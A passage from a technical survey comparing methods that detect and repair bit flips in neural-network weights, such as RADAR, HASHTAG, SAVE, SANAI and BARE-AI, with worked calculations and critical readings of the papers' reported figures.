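Before deployment, RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512. The groups are interleaved, meaning each group's members come from regularly spaced positions in the layer, so flips close together tend to fall in different groups. In the paper's small illustration, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.

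The next step is masking. A secret 16-bit key, different for each layer, determines whether RADAR adds a weight to the group's total or subtracts it. The total M then gives a signature of two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If M is 300, then S_A is 1 and S_B is 0. Suppose the top bit of a weight of 12 flips, changing the weight to −116, and the key makes RADAR add this weight. M falls by 128 to 172, so S_A becomes 0 and S_B becomes 1.

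A single flip of a top bit changes M by 128, so it always changes S_B. Two such flips in one group either shift M by 256, which changes S_A, or cancel out. With a random key, they cancel about half the time. Interleaving makes this rarer because two flips are less likely to fall in the same group.

The correct signatures stay in on-chip memory, which Li and colleagues assume an attacker cannot alter. Whenever the processor fetches a group of weights, it recomputes the group's signature. If the result differs from the stored signature, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. Most trained weights are close to zero, so zero is usually a better substitute than a value that is wrong by 128.

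In 100 attacks on ResNet-18 with ten flips each, RADAR detected an average of more than 9.5 flips per attack. The next table gives accuracy with interleaving.

| Network | Weights per group | Accuracy before the flips | After ten chosen flips | After zeroing flagged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
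| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

Smaller groups recover more accuracy because RADAR erases fewer good weights along with each bad one, but they need more signatures. ResNet-18 needs 5.6 KB of signatures with groups of 512, while the much smaller ResNet-20 needs 8.2 KB with groups of 8. The paper's abstract gives ResNet-18's recovered accuracy as above 69%, but none of the results in the table support that figure.

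On a simulated eight-core processor, Li and colleagues found that RADAR with interleaving added 1.83% to the inference time of ResNet-18 and 5.27% to that of ResNet-20. Their headline figure of less than 1% for ResNet-18 leaves out interleaving. A CRC on the same groups added 9.7% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-20, and its reference values took 36.4 KB and 28.7 KB respectively.

These detection rates do not apply to radiation, which flips all eight bits of a weight equally often. A flip in bit 6 changes M by 64, so it moves M across a multiple of 128 only about half the time. The chance halves with each lower bit and is below 1% for bit 0. A single flip in a random bit therefore has about a 25% chance of changing the signature. Li and colleagues also describe a three-bit signature, which would always detect a single flip in bit 6 and raise the average to about 37%.

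RADAR therefore reads stored bits but mainly detects large changes. In an INT8 network, this is a reasonable way to separate flips that may be critical from those that are probably harmless. RADAR's response is less suited to random flips. If a flip in a low bit happens to change the signature, RADAR zeroes the whole group of 512 weights, which may alter the network far more than the flip did. Reloading the group from a golden copy would avoid this. The signatures cover only the 8-bit weights, so the 32-bit biases would need a separate check. Flips in those biases caused most of the damage in the INT8 segmentation network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested.

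### HASHTAG

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time by checking only some of the layers. Before deployment, it estimates how much the network's error would change if individual weights changed sign. It then scores each layer by averaging the estimates for its five most sensitive weights, and selects the highest-scoring layers to check.

It then computes an 8-bit value for each selected layer with the Pearson hash. This hash uses a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a fixed value h_0, it processes the layer's weights x_1, x_2 and so on, one byte at a time:

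h_i = T[h_(i−1) XOR x_i]

XOR compares two bytes and gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. The last value computed is the layer's hash. HASHTAG processes the weights in a secret order, so an attacker who knows the method and the table cannot work out the correct hash.

If only one weight has changed, the hash always changes. The altered byte gives a different XOR result, which selects a different entry in T. No two entries in T are equal, so h_i differs from its original value. Every later step preserves the difference because the remaining weights are unchanged. If two or more weights have changed, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with probability 1/256.

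When l of the checked layers each contain several changed weights, the chance that all their hashes still match is (1/256)^l. The paper calls this expression a lower bound on detection, but it is the chance of a miss. The chance of detection is

1 − (1/256)^l

or about 99.6% for one layer.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six INT8 image classifiers 50 times. Detecting every attack required checking one layer in VGG11 and AlexNet, two in ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, three in ResNet-34 and five in MobileNetV2. Detecting all 50 attacks on a model is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 94%. There were no false alarms, as expected, since unchanged weights always give the same hash. A false alarm could occur only if there were an error in the reference data or the calculation.

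HASHTAG's main weakness is that it checks only some layers. The attacks in the test concentrated on the sensitive layers, but random flips hit each layer in proportion to the memory it occupies. If the selected layers hold 10% of a network's weights, HASHTAG misses about 90% of single random flips in the weights. Within the selected layers, it raises an alarm for any single flip, even a harmless one. It cannot repair the weights, so the user has to reload them.

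Hashing takes little memory and time. Each checked layer needs 257 bytes, 256 for a table and one for the hash. On a Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded systems, hashing two layers of ResNet-18 took 0.7 milliseconds, about 0.35% of the 198.5 milliseconds that inference took on the board's graphics processor.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report that HASHTAG's relative overhead is 175 to 183 times lower than RADAR's. Their method of comparison favours HASHTAG. They divide the hashing time by the inference time on the board's main processor, which is 20.9 seconds for ResNet-18, about a hundred times as long as on the graphics processor. They also compare hashes of seven layers of ResNet-18 with RADAR signatures that cover every layer.

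### Comparing weights with a second copy

A full copy allows exact comparison and complete repair, but it is as large as the model and its bits can flip too. If the model and the copy sit in equally exposed memory, half of all flips hit the copy, and a difference between the two doesn't show which is right. The copy therefore needs better memory, ECC or its own checksum. The operator can instead keep three copies and take a majority vote on each bit.

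SAVE, designed for small computers with a graphics processor (GPU), checks the weights against a clean copy in main memory. Zheng and colleagues assume that other methods protect this copy from flips. SAVE loads the weights into ordinary GPU memory and runs the first layer. A separate copying unit on the GPU then sends that layer's weights back to main memory. The CPU compares them with the clean copy while the GPU calculates the next layer. If they differ, SAVE restarts the calculation from the affected layer.

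If a program checks a weight before using it, the check misses any flip that happens between the check and the use. SAVE avoids this by comparing the weights after the layer has used them, so a match means that they were also correct during the calculation. The exception is a bit that flips before the calculation and flips back before the comparison, which Zheng and colleagues consider too rare to matter.

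Flips can also hit the layer's inputs and outputs, which have no clean copy. SAVE keeps as many of these as possible in a few megabytes of GPU memory assumed to be free of flips, and checks the range of the rest or recalculates them. Together with the weight comparison, these protections increased inference time by 8% on average and CPU use by 20%, and they need as much extra main memory as the model occupies. With FP16 or INT8 numbers, inference time for one image classifier increased by 10% to 15%.

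In simulations, SAVE preserved the accuracy of an image classifier and a decision-making model despite up to 4,096 flips in consecutive addresses. Without protection, three consecutive flips reduced accuracy to below 5%. The paper counts ECC's accuracy as 0% once two bits have flipped, because the program stops or the inference fails. This scoring treats a reported error the same as a silent wrong answer, although a reported error is much less harmful for many operators, who can reload the weights and repeat the calculation.

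SAVE's weight comparison covers every bit, including many whose flips are harmless. Zheng and colleagues scanned all 374 million weight bits in an FP32 ResNet-18 and found that about 87% could be flipped individually without harming accuracy. At that rate, most of the single random flips that cause SAVE to repeat a layer would not have harmed accuracy.

The approach also becomes harder to use as models grow. Copying back the 8 GB of INT8 weights in Llama-3-8B over a 32 GB/s link would take a quarter of a second. A language model normally uses all its weights for every word or part of a word it generates, so the copying would probably take longer than the calculation. Zheng and colleagues focus on small models and leave language models to future work.

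### Testing each multiplication

Most of a network's calculation consists of multiplying a table of inputs by a table of weights, and simple algebra offers a way to test the result without repeating the work. Let X hold the inputs, with one input per row, and let W hold a layer's weights. The layer computes Y = XW. If **1** is a column of ones, then W**1** is the list of row sums of W, and

Y**1** = X(W**1**)

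The program computes W**1** once from clean weights and stores it. After each multiplication, it adds up the outputs for each input and compares the total with X(W**1**).

With inputs 2 and 3 and weight rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), the outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, which add up to 31. The stored row sums are 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If bit 3 of the weight 5 flips, the weight becomes 13 and the first output becomes 41. The outputs then add up to 55 instead of 31, so the test fails.

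If the second input had been 0, the flipped weight would not have affected the output and the test would have passed. ReLU produces many zeros, so the test can miss a flip on some inputs and catch it on others. Two changes in the same row of W can also cancel. The test lies between an integrity check and a behavioural monitor, because it compares results with clean weights but detects a flip only when it affects the current multiplication. It also detects errors in the arithmetic. Layers usually add their biases after the multiplication, so biases need a separate check.

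For a layer with 512 outputs, the test adds one multiplication for every 512 the layer already performs, or about 0.2%, plus the additions to sum the outputs. It also stores one number for every 512 weights. Integer arithmetic allows an exact comparison as long as the totals do not overflow. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides of the comparison differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the program has to allow a tolerance.

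The choice of tolerance made a large difference in the experiments of Granat, Wagstaff and colleagues, in *Simulating and Detecting Radiation-Induced Errors for Onboard Machine Learning*. Working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, they tested support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that also relies on multiplying large tables. They measured the largest difference between the two sides, scaled by the size of the inputs:

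ε = max |Y**1** − X(W**1**)| / C

where C is a scaling factor computed from the two tables. An alarm followed if ε exceeded the tolerance.

In a letter-recognition task with simulated radiation, 42 of 100 runs gave a wrong final output. With a strict limit on alarms, the test detected about 70% of the wrong runs and raised no alarms in the others. When it detected 90%, it also raised an alarm in 58% of the runs with correct output. Bits had flipped in every run, so these alarms, which Granat and colleagues call false, were responses to harmless flips. At twice the simulated flip rate, the test detected 85% of wrong runs without any such alarms, probably because several flips together were more likely to exceed the tolerance.

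Granat and colleagues computed the checksum just before each multiplication instead of storing it in advance. This detects flips that occur during the multiplication, but not weights that had already changed, because both sides of the comparison would use the same wrong weight and match. Checking stored weights requires row sums computed from the clean weights and kept in protected memory.

### When to run the check

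A check at loading time, such as verifying a hash or signature, detects damage to the stored file or errors in copying it. It runs once, so it takes almost no computing time over the life of the model, but any flip after loading remains undetected until the next load.

Checking weights on every fetch limits the harm much more. Hardware ECC tests each word as the processor reads it, and RADAR tests each group of weights before the network uses it. A flip in a rarely used weight may go undetected for a long time, but no calculation uses that weight in the meantime. SAVE and the multiplication test raise the alarm just after the calculation, so the program can still discard the result.

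A periodic scan reads all the weights at fixed intervals. If a flip is equally likely at any moment and the scan runs every T hours, the detection delay ranges from zero to T hours and averages

mean detection delay = T/2

This leaves out the scan time, which is normally short. In *RADAR*, one CRC pass over ResNet-18 took 0.317 seconds on the simulated processor, compared with 3.268 seconds for one inference.

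| CRC schedule | Added processor time | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every inference | 9.7% of inference time | A few seconds at most |
| Every minute | 0.5% of each minute | 30 seconds |
| Every hour | 0.009% of each hour | 30 minutes |
| Every day | 0.0004% of each day | 12 hours |

Even a relatively slow check takes little computing time overall if the program runs it once an hour, so the work done before the check detects a flip matters more. A satellite that classifies 10,000 images a day would process an average of about 208 between a flip and the next hourly scan, or 5,000 if the scan were daily. Nearly all those results are still usable if the flip is harmless, but if it is critical, the operator may have to discard them or, if the satellite has kept the images, classify them again.

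The average delay is a poor guide for deliberate tampering, because an attacker may choose when to act. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which flips made while a model was running got past periodic checks, so they built RADAR into every inference.

A scan also covers only the copy of the weights it reads. A model may exist as a file in flash memory, as a working copy in DRAM and, for a fraction of a second at a time, as small pieces in the processor's on-chip memory. If a bit flips in DRAM but the scan reads the file, the hash will match even though the network is using a wrong weight.

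## Protecting only the bits and layers that matter most

Check bits on every weight take up memory, and many of these check bits protect bits whose flips would do no harm. Selective protection applies exact checking and repair only to the bits whose flips do the most damage. How well it works depends on how accurately the bits are ranked by the damage their flips would cause.

### Weight nulling

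An early scheme gave up the least valuable bit of each weight to protect the others. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, stored each weight as a 16-bit number giving its position between the network's smallest and largest weights. They then replaced the last bit with a parity bit, which barely reduced precision. When a weight failed its parity check, the program set it to zero, a method the paper calls weight nulling.

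As with RADAR, zero is usually closer to the original weight than the damaged value. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by half the distance between the smallest and largest weights, while zeroing the weight changes it only by its original magnitude.

Qin and colleagues looked for the highest bit error rate (the share of stored bits that are wrong) at which a network kept, on average, at least 95% of its original accuracy.

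| Task | Tolerable error rate without nulling | With nulling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 0.0001% | 0.025% |
| Film reviews, errors in the recurrent layer | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network has about 2.8 million weights, so its tolerance rose from roughly 900 wrong bits to 45,000. Networks that already tolerated many errors gained much less.

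Damaged weights with an even number of flips pass the parity check. They make up fewer than 1% of damaged weights at an error rate of 0.1%, but about 14% at an error rate of 2.1%. Nulling also erases a weight when only one of its low bits has changed.

### Choosing the layers

Rahaman and colleagues designed SANAI to repair the important bits instead of erasing weights. For image classifiers, it begins with an experiment on the network itself. The program flips 2% of the bits in one layer, measures the accuracy, and repeats this for every layer. Each layer's sensitivity is

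S = A_clean − A_flipped

where A_flipped is the average accuracy with flips in that layer alone. Starting with the most sensitive layer, SANAI then selects layers until they hold a chosen share of the weights, usually between 10% and 40%. In the networks that Rahaman and colleagues studied, a few early or narrow layers were fragile but held few weights, while the large later layers tolerated errors well.

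Within the selected layers, SANAI normally protects only the top three or four of each weight's eight bits. If it protects four, flipping a single unprotected bit changes the stored integer by at most 8.

The damage from bit flips can be concentrated in part of a network. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Rahaman and colleagues estimated how much harm an attack on each weight could do, then protected the 14 layers that held the 1% of weights with the highest estimates. Those layers made up 24.8% of the network. At a bit error rate of 6%, accuracy was 95.0% with this protection and 15.0% without it.

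The share of weights that needs protection depends on the method used to convert the network to INT8. With LSQ, which learns the scales during training, ResNet-18 reached only 27.4% accuracy at a 12% error rate when 18.6% of its weights were protected. Protecting 36.6% raised accuracy to 85.8%. With ordinary conversion after training, protecting 19.3% of the weights gave 93.1% accuracy.

For attacks on language models, SANAI ranks layers by calculation instead of trial flips. Let w be a weight and g its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as w changes. Reversing the sign of w changes it by 2|w|, so the error changes by approximately 2|g × w|. SANAI adds up |g × w| over the weights in each layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar use the same kind of estimate to choose which layers to hash. The estimate is quick to compute because one backward pass gives all the gradients, but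 it assumes that the error changes linearly with the weight, which is doubtful for a change as large as a flipped top bit.

The way layers are ranked can decide whether the protection works. In one test, ten chosen bit flips cut the MMLU score of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, from 45.6% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing on this four-option multiple-choice exam. Ranking layers by the size of their weights selected 32 large layers but missed the damaged one, and the score stayed at 25.8%. Ranking by |g × w| selected 118 small layers with about the same total number of weights, and SANAI restored the score to 45.6%.

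Selecting whole layers is also rather coarse. *MRFI* (2023), which presents a tool for injecting errors into neural networks, reports that sensitivity varied more between the channels within a layer than between layers. Protecting an entire layer may therefore cover many tolerant channels while leaving fragile ones in other layers unprotected. SANAI measures how trial flips affect average accuracy, so a layer that matters mainly for one rare class could rank too low.

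### How many errors the code can repair

SANAI uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code that can repair several flips in one codeword (a group of data bits and its check bits). The stronger of its two versions adds 88 check bits to every 48 data bits, for example the top three bits of 16 weights, and can repair up to 12 wrong bits per codeword.

Rahaman and colleagues calculate the chance of failure from the standard codeword length, n = 127. (The 48 data bits and 88 check bits add up to 136, possibly because the software pads the check bits to whole bytes.) If each bit is wrong independently with probability p, a codeword fails when it contains more than t errors:

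P(failure) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = t + 1 to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The average number of errors is np, so most codewords survive if

p < t/n

This code can correct up to 12 errors in each 127-bit codeword, so its limit, t/n, is 9.4%. The version that corrects only four errors has a limit of 3.1%. Even when the error rate p is below the limit, some codewords can have too many errors to correct, because the number of errors varies between codewords. At p = 6%, the average codeword has 7.6 errors, but about 4% of codewords have more than 12.

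SANAI's main results nevertheless go up to an error rate of 12%, above the 9.4% limit. This is possible because the tests put errors only in the protected layers and kept the layers that hold the check bits free of them. Only the 48 data bits of each codeword could then go wrong, which raises the effective limit to 12/48, or 25%. The formula gives very different failure rates in the two situations:

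| Bit error rate | Failed codewords if only the data bits are exposed | Failed codewords if all 127 bits are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1 in 900 million | 0.012% |
| 6% | 0.0003% | 4.2% |
| 12% | 0.35% | 77% |

The paper's figures for exposed data bits contain a mistake. It gives a failure probability of 0.013% at a 3% error rate but only 0.0003% at 6%, although more errors cannot make failure less likely. The 0.013% figure is close to the result for all 127 bits, so the figures probably mix the two cases.

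### Where the check bits go

With three protected bits per weight, the strong code needs 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits for every protected weight. SANAI stores these check bits in the low bits of weights in the tolerant layers, so they take up no extra memory. Each of these carrier weights can hold five check bits.

The weights are stored as integers from about -127 to 127. Hiding one bit in a weight changes its integer by at most 1, while hiding five can change it by up to 16, even if the program picks the nearest suitable value. The CIFAR classifiers still had the same accuracy as before, to two decimal places, when no errors were present.

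The space in the carriers limits how much of a network SANAI can protect. If ρ is the protected share of the weights, the check bits fit only if

5.5 × ρ ≤ 5 × (1 − ρ)

This gives a maximum of 5/10.5, or about 48%. The maximum drops to about 41% if SANAI protects four bits per weight, because each protected weight then needs 7.3 check bits. Networks with 4-bit weights have too few spare low bits for the scheme to work. Their check bits would take up about 70% of the model's bits, but the carriers have room for only 18%.

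When the protected share exceeds the ceiling, SANAI stores the surplus check bits in the low bits of the protected layers, where errors can reach them. In one test, raising the protected share of ResNet-18 from 24.8% to 56.5% reduced its accuracy at a 6% error rate from 95.0% to 79.1%. The paper describes this as "no gain", which understates the loss. Exceeding the ceiling is not always harmful, though. Another run with 52.8% of the weights protected kept 95.0% accuracy even at a 12% error rate.

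Like RADAR, SANAI puts neighbouring weights into different groups. It shuffles the weights with a secret key before dividing them into codewords. Rahaman and colleagues tested 500 chosen flips in ResNet-18 with the code that repairs up to four errors per codeword. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy fell to 10.1%. After shuffling, the same flips put no more than three errors in any codeword, and accuracy was 94.9%. Shuffling doesn't help against independent random flips, but it should help when one particle strike damages several neighbouring weights.

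### What happens when errors reach the carriers

Rahaman and colleagues state that SANAI keeps accuracy within about one percentage point of normal at error rates up to 12%. Their results support this for some networks but not for others, even when the carriers are error-free.

| Network and images | Protected share | Accuracy without errors | At 6% errors | At 12% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
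| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 30.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 43.5% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The error rates in the table apply only to the protected layers. In the ResNet-18 test, those layers held 19.3% of the weights, so a 12% error rate there corresponds to about 2.3% of the network's bits.

The paper's limitations section includes a test with errors spread across all of ResNet-18, including the carriers. At a 12% error rate, accuracy was 89.3% if the key also determined the position of each check bit, 78.8% if the check bits were stored in order, and 10.8% without protection. SANAI still helps a great deal, but accuracy now drops by nearly six percentage points. By the formula, 77% of codewords should fail when errors can reach every bit, which suggests a much worse result. The test may have exposed the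 codewords to fewer errors than the formula assumes, so 89.3% is a weak basis for predicting how other networks would behave.

The language-model results suggest the same conclusion. Rahaman and colleagues kept the carriers free of errors when they measured perplexity, but when they measured exam scores, some of the check bits were in the protected layers, where they were exposed to errors.

| Model | Perplexity without errors | Perplexity at 6% errors | MMLU score without errors | MMLU score at 6% errors |
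|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.81 | 11.89 | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.36 | 10.74 | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.72 | 7.72 | 77.9% | 51.9% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the larger model's drop in exam score to the exposed check bits. But the measure also changed from perplexity to exam score, and exam questions may detect damage that perplexity misses.

The assumption of error-free carriers could hold if an engineer lowers the voltage only in the memory that stores the protected layers. It does not hold for radiation, which can hit any layer, but radiation causes far fewer errors than there were in these tests. Wang and colleagues estimate 150 flips a day in 40 megabytes in low Earth orbit. At that rate, weights that were never reloaded would take about 350 years to reach a 6% error rate. A much weaker code would be enough for the protected bits of a satellite's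 network, and most flips would land in unprotected bits.

SANAI's advantage over earlier schemes that hide check bits in the weights is fairly small. At a 6% error rate, with errors arriving in bursts, it kept an average of 97% of the original accuracy across eight networks, compared with 94% for the best earlier scheme and 1% for weight nulling. The figures for the earlier schemes come from another paper that used different trained networks, and some look doubtful. For example, weight nulling is listed at 0.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%.

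### Higher bits are not always more damaging

SANAI, like RADAR, assumes that flipping a higher bit does more harm. Flipping a higher bit does change the stored number more, but Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriFI*, report many exceptions to the assumption about harm once the effect has passed through the rest of the network. They studied small networks for high-radiation environments, including one that compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN. The chip for that network keeps three copies of its registers and takes a majority vote, which adds at least 200% to its area. Identifying the bits that need this protection and protecting only those would save a lot of hardware.

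One cause of the exceptions is that ReLU sets negative sums to 0. Suppose a weight is stored as 12 with a scale of 0.01, its input is 1, and the whole sum is 0.30. Flipping bit 7 lowers the sum by 1.28 to −0.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output changes by 0.30. Flipping the lower bit 6 raises the sum by 0.64 to 0.94, so the output changes by 0.64, more than twice as much.

Weng and colleagues score how consistently the rule that higher bits are more sensitive holds in each network. A score of +1 means the rule always holds, 0 means it fails as often as it holds, and −1 means it always fails. Their three networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. If the score is the share of comparisons that follow the rule minus the share that break it, the rule held in only 63% to 70% of comparisons.

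*MRFI*, by contrast, found that in networks with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, lower bits always tolerated errors better than higher ones. The two findings are compatible if *MRFI*'s result describes the average effect of each bit position while the exceptions concern individual bits. *TreeFI* (2026) found that the effect of a flip could also vary greatly with the original value, even at the same bit position in the same layer. It tested activations in a small image classifier instead of stored weights.

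Protecting the top bits is a sensible way to reduce average damage, but a flip in an unprotected lower bit can still be critical. To find critical bits, the PrioriFI program first ranks weights by the Hessian, which measures how sharply the network's error curves as a weight changes, and starts by flipping their top bits. After each flip, it uses the measured damage to choose the next bit.

| Network | Hessian ranking, speed-up over random testing | PrioriFI, speed-up over random testing |
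|---|---|---|
| Particle-detector data compressor (ECON-T) | 22.7 times | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

The speed-ups are for finding half of a network's sensitive bits. Learning from earlier flips helped in the first two networks but not in the CIFAR-10 classifier, which followed the bit-position rule most closely.

An operator can also test a ranking by flipping bits in the weights it places first. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) does this with weights chosen at random, by size, and by a score that traces the network's output back to individual weights. Accuracy falls fastest under the ranking that best identifies the sensitive weights. For selective protection, it is at least as important to test the network with bits flipped only in the part that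 will be left unprotected, to check that it still works.

### The part left unchecked

In one test on ImageNet, SANAI protected 10% of ResNet-18's weights. After 500 chosen flips, it repaired every damaged codeword, but accuracy was only 1.5% because of flips in the unprotected 90%. In a similar test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten chosen flips reduced the exam score to 27.0%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference, because the damaged layer was outside the selected set. At 30%, the set included that layer and the score returned to 71.0%.

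Random flips usually miss the protected bits as well. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 with 19.3% of its weights protected, the protected bits make up about 7% of the stored bits, and their hidden check bits make up another 13%. A single random flip therefore has about an 80% chance of hitting neither, and then SANAI raises no alarm. Most of these flips are probably harmless, but SANAI provides no way to tell. Even a successful repair restores only the top bits of the weights, so their other bits may still be wrong.

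SANAI's chip design checks nearly every bit. For each block of 16 weights, it stores 14 check bits in the lowest bits of 14 weights. The checker adds 0.41% to the area of a small AI chip and needs no extra memory, but it only detects errors, so repairing them requires a separate method. Rahaman and colleagues say that it detects every single-bit flip, but they also describe each codeword as containing only 126 of the block's 128 bits, which leaves out the lowest bit of two weights.

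An operator still needs a CRC or a hash over every bit to show that the whole file is unchanged. SANAI alters the file by hiding check bits in the weights, so a hash or signature that the publisher made earlier will no longer match. Someone has to compute a new one after SANAI writes the check bits and before the model goes into service.

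## Monitors that read activations and outputs

Before deployment, an engineer runs the undamaged network on many ordinary inputs and records its activations or outputs. In service, a behavioural monitor compares new values with that record and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It needs no inputs with known answers, so it can work on the images a satellite is already processing.

### Limits on activation values

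The simplest record of normal activations is their range. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran 143,000 training photographs through three FP32 image classifiers and recorded the smallest and largest activations at chosen points in each network. The lower limits were all zero, and the upper limits varied by layer, from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16. With undamaged weights, no test image produced a value outside these limits, so there were no false alarms.

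They then flipped one random bit in one weight for each test image and recorded whether the answer changed and whether any activation left its range.

| Network | Flips that made the answer wrong | Wrong answers that came with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | 2.2% | 98.9% |

Apart from runs that produced infinity or "not a number", almost every alarm coincided with a wrong answer. The monitor therefore raised no alarm for nearly all the harmless flips. It did less well when the flips hit activations instead of weights. In VGG-16, 18% of those alarms came from faults that left the answer unchanged.

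Range limits work well for FP32 networks because the dangerous flips make a weight enormous, and the activations grow with it. A flip in an INT8 weight, however, may change the answer while every activation stays within its limits. INT8 networks also normally cap each layer's output at the largest 8-bit value, so a monitor would have to read the wider sums before the cap to detect an excess.

The same limits can reduce the damage. Geissler and colleagues compared replacing out-of-range activations with the limit and with zero. One bad weight can affect a filter's output across the whole image, so using the limit may leave a large patch of maximum values, whereas using zero removes it. With ten flips per run in the sign and exponent bits, at least half the answers were wrong without protection. Setting out-of-range values to zero cut this to about 1%. The flipped weights remain in memory,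 though, and can trigger the alarm again on the next image.

### BARE-AI

A range records only the extremes. *BARE-AI* uses more of the information in each layer, in four steps.

Counters built into the AI chip collect statistics on each layer's activations as the network runs. These include the mean, the variance, the share of values near zero, and kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. Another statistic compares the pattern of activations with a stored reference.

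Next, a classifier trained on data from undamaged copies of a network and copies with flipped bits decides whether the statistics look normal. An adjustable threshold is set two standard deviations above the average score for undamaged runs. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2.3% of undamaged runs would exceed the threshold.

After an alarm, the system looks for the damaged layer. If a layer has k statistics, with current values v_j and clean values c_j, its activation shift index is

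ASI = (1/k) × Σ |v_j − c_j| / (c_j + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the share of near-zero activations falls from 0.60 to 0.48 and the variance rises from 2.0 to 2.6. These are changes of 20% and 30%, so the index for the two statistics is 0.25. The system subtracts the layer's usual index and flags layers where the remainder is unusually large.

Finally, it repairs the flagged layers without a golden copy. For each weight w it computes

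z = (w − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's original weights. If z is too far from zero, the system resets the weight to μ. In a layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight that has changed from 0.12 to −1.16 has a z of about −23, so the system sets it to 0.

This repair suits weights that have become far too large. In one test it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to the original 75.3%. It is less suited to sign flips, because a weight that changes from 0.2 to −0.2 is as far from a mean of zero as before, and the filter cannot distinguish it from an unchanged large weight. After 100 sign flips in ResNet-18, repair raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% originally. It also did little for language models. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the flips.

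*BARE-AI* reports detection of up to 98% on vision models and 74% to 95% on language models. These figures are accuracies, meaning the share of all runs, damaged and undamaged, that the classifier labelled correctly. They are not the share of flips it caught. The false-alarm rates for vision models depend on the test:

| Flips tested | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random flip | 91.3% | 4.2% |
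| 8 random flips | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 random flips | 92.8% to 93.2% | 3.6% to 3.9% |
| Exponent bits | 95% to 98% | 2% to 3% |
| Sign bit | 90% to 93% | 5% |
| Mantissa bits | 70% to 75% | 10% to 15% |

The paper gives no false-alarm rates for language models, and some of the rates in the table may be too low. For mantissa bits, the paper reports missed flips in 15% to 20% of cases. Accuracy, false alarms and misses add up to 100%, which suggests that each is a share of all runs. If half the runs were undamaged, the false-alarm rate on undamaged networks would be twice the reported rate, or 20% to 30%.

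The 91.3% accuracy for a single random flip is also hard to reconcile with the other rows. Mantissa bits make up 23 of the 32 bits in an FP32 weight, so if random flips hit all 32 equally often, the accuracies for the three kinds of bit imply an overall accuracy of at most about 81%. The paper does not state which number format the single-flip test used.

The training labels for BARE-AI's classifier mark every copy with flipped bits as compromised, even if the copy's answers are as good as before. An alarm over a harmless flip therefore counts as a correct detection. Although BARE-AI monitors the network's behaviour, its classifier is trained to detect whether any bits have flipped, as an integrity check does.

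The full set of counters adds about 10% to inference time, just under 3% to energy use and just under 4% to chip area. Using only 20 counters reduces the added time to 6.3%, with 93.6% detection accuracy. The accuracy figures come from a combination of three classifiers run on a graphics processor, while the overhead figures come from a circuit design for a tiny network that would imitate these larger classifiers on the chip.

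### BitShield and corrupted program code

*BITSHIELD*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, protects networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, with the weights and machine instructions in one file. It reduces each of the network's answers to a single number.

A classifier with n classes gives each class i a probability y_i. BitShield measures how far these probabilities are from a pure guess, in which every class has probability 1/n. It then computes how sensitive that distance is to each weight in the last layer and adds up the absolute values. For a standard classifier, the total simplifies to

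g = Σ |y_i − 1/n| × Σ |h_j|

where the h_j are the activations entering the last layer. With ten classes, the first sum is 0 for a pure guess and 1.8 for complete certainty. A flip that makes the network indecisive therefore tends to lower g, while one that inflates the activations tends to raise it. If a flip replaces one confident answer with another and leaves the activations at their usual size, g may hardly change.

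To set the limits, Chen and colleagues compute g for the training images and widen the observed range:

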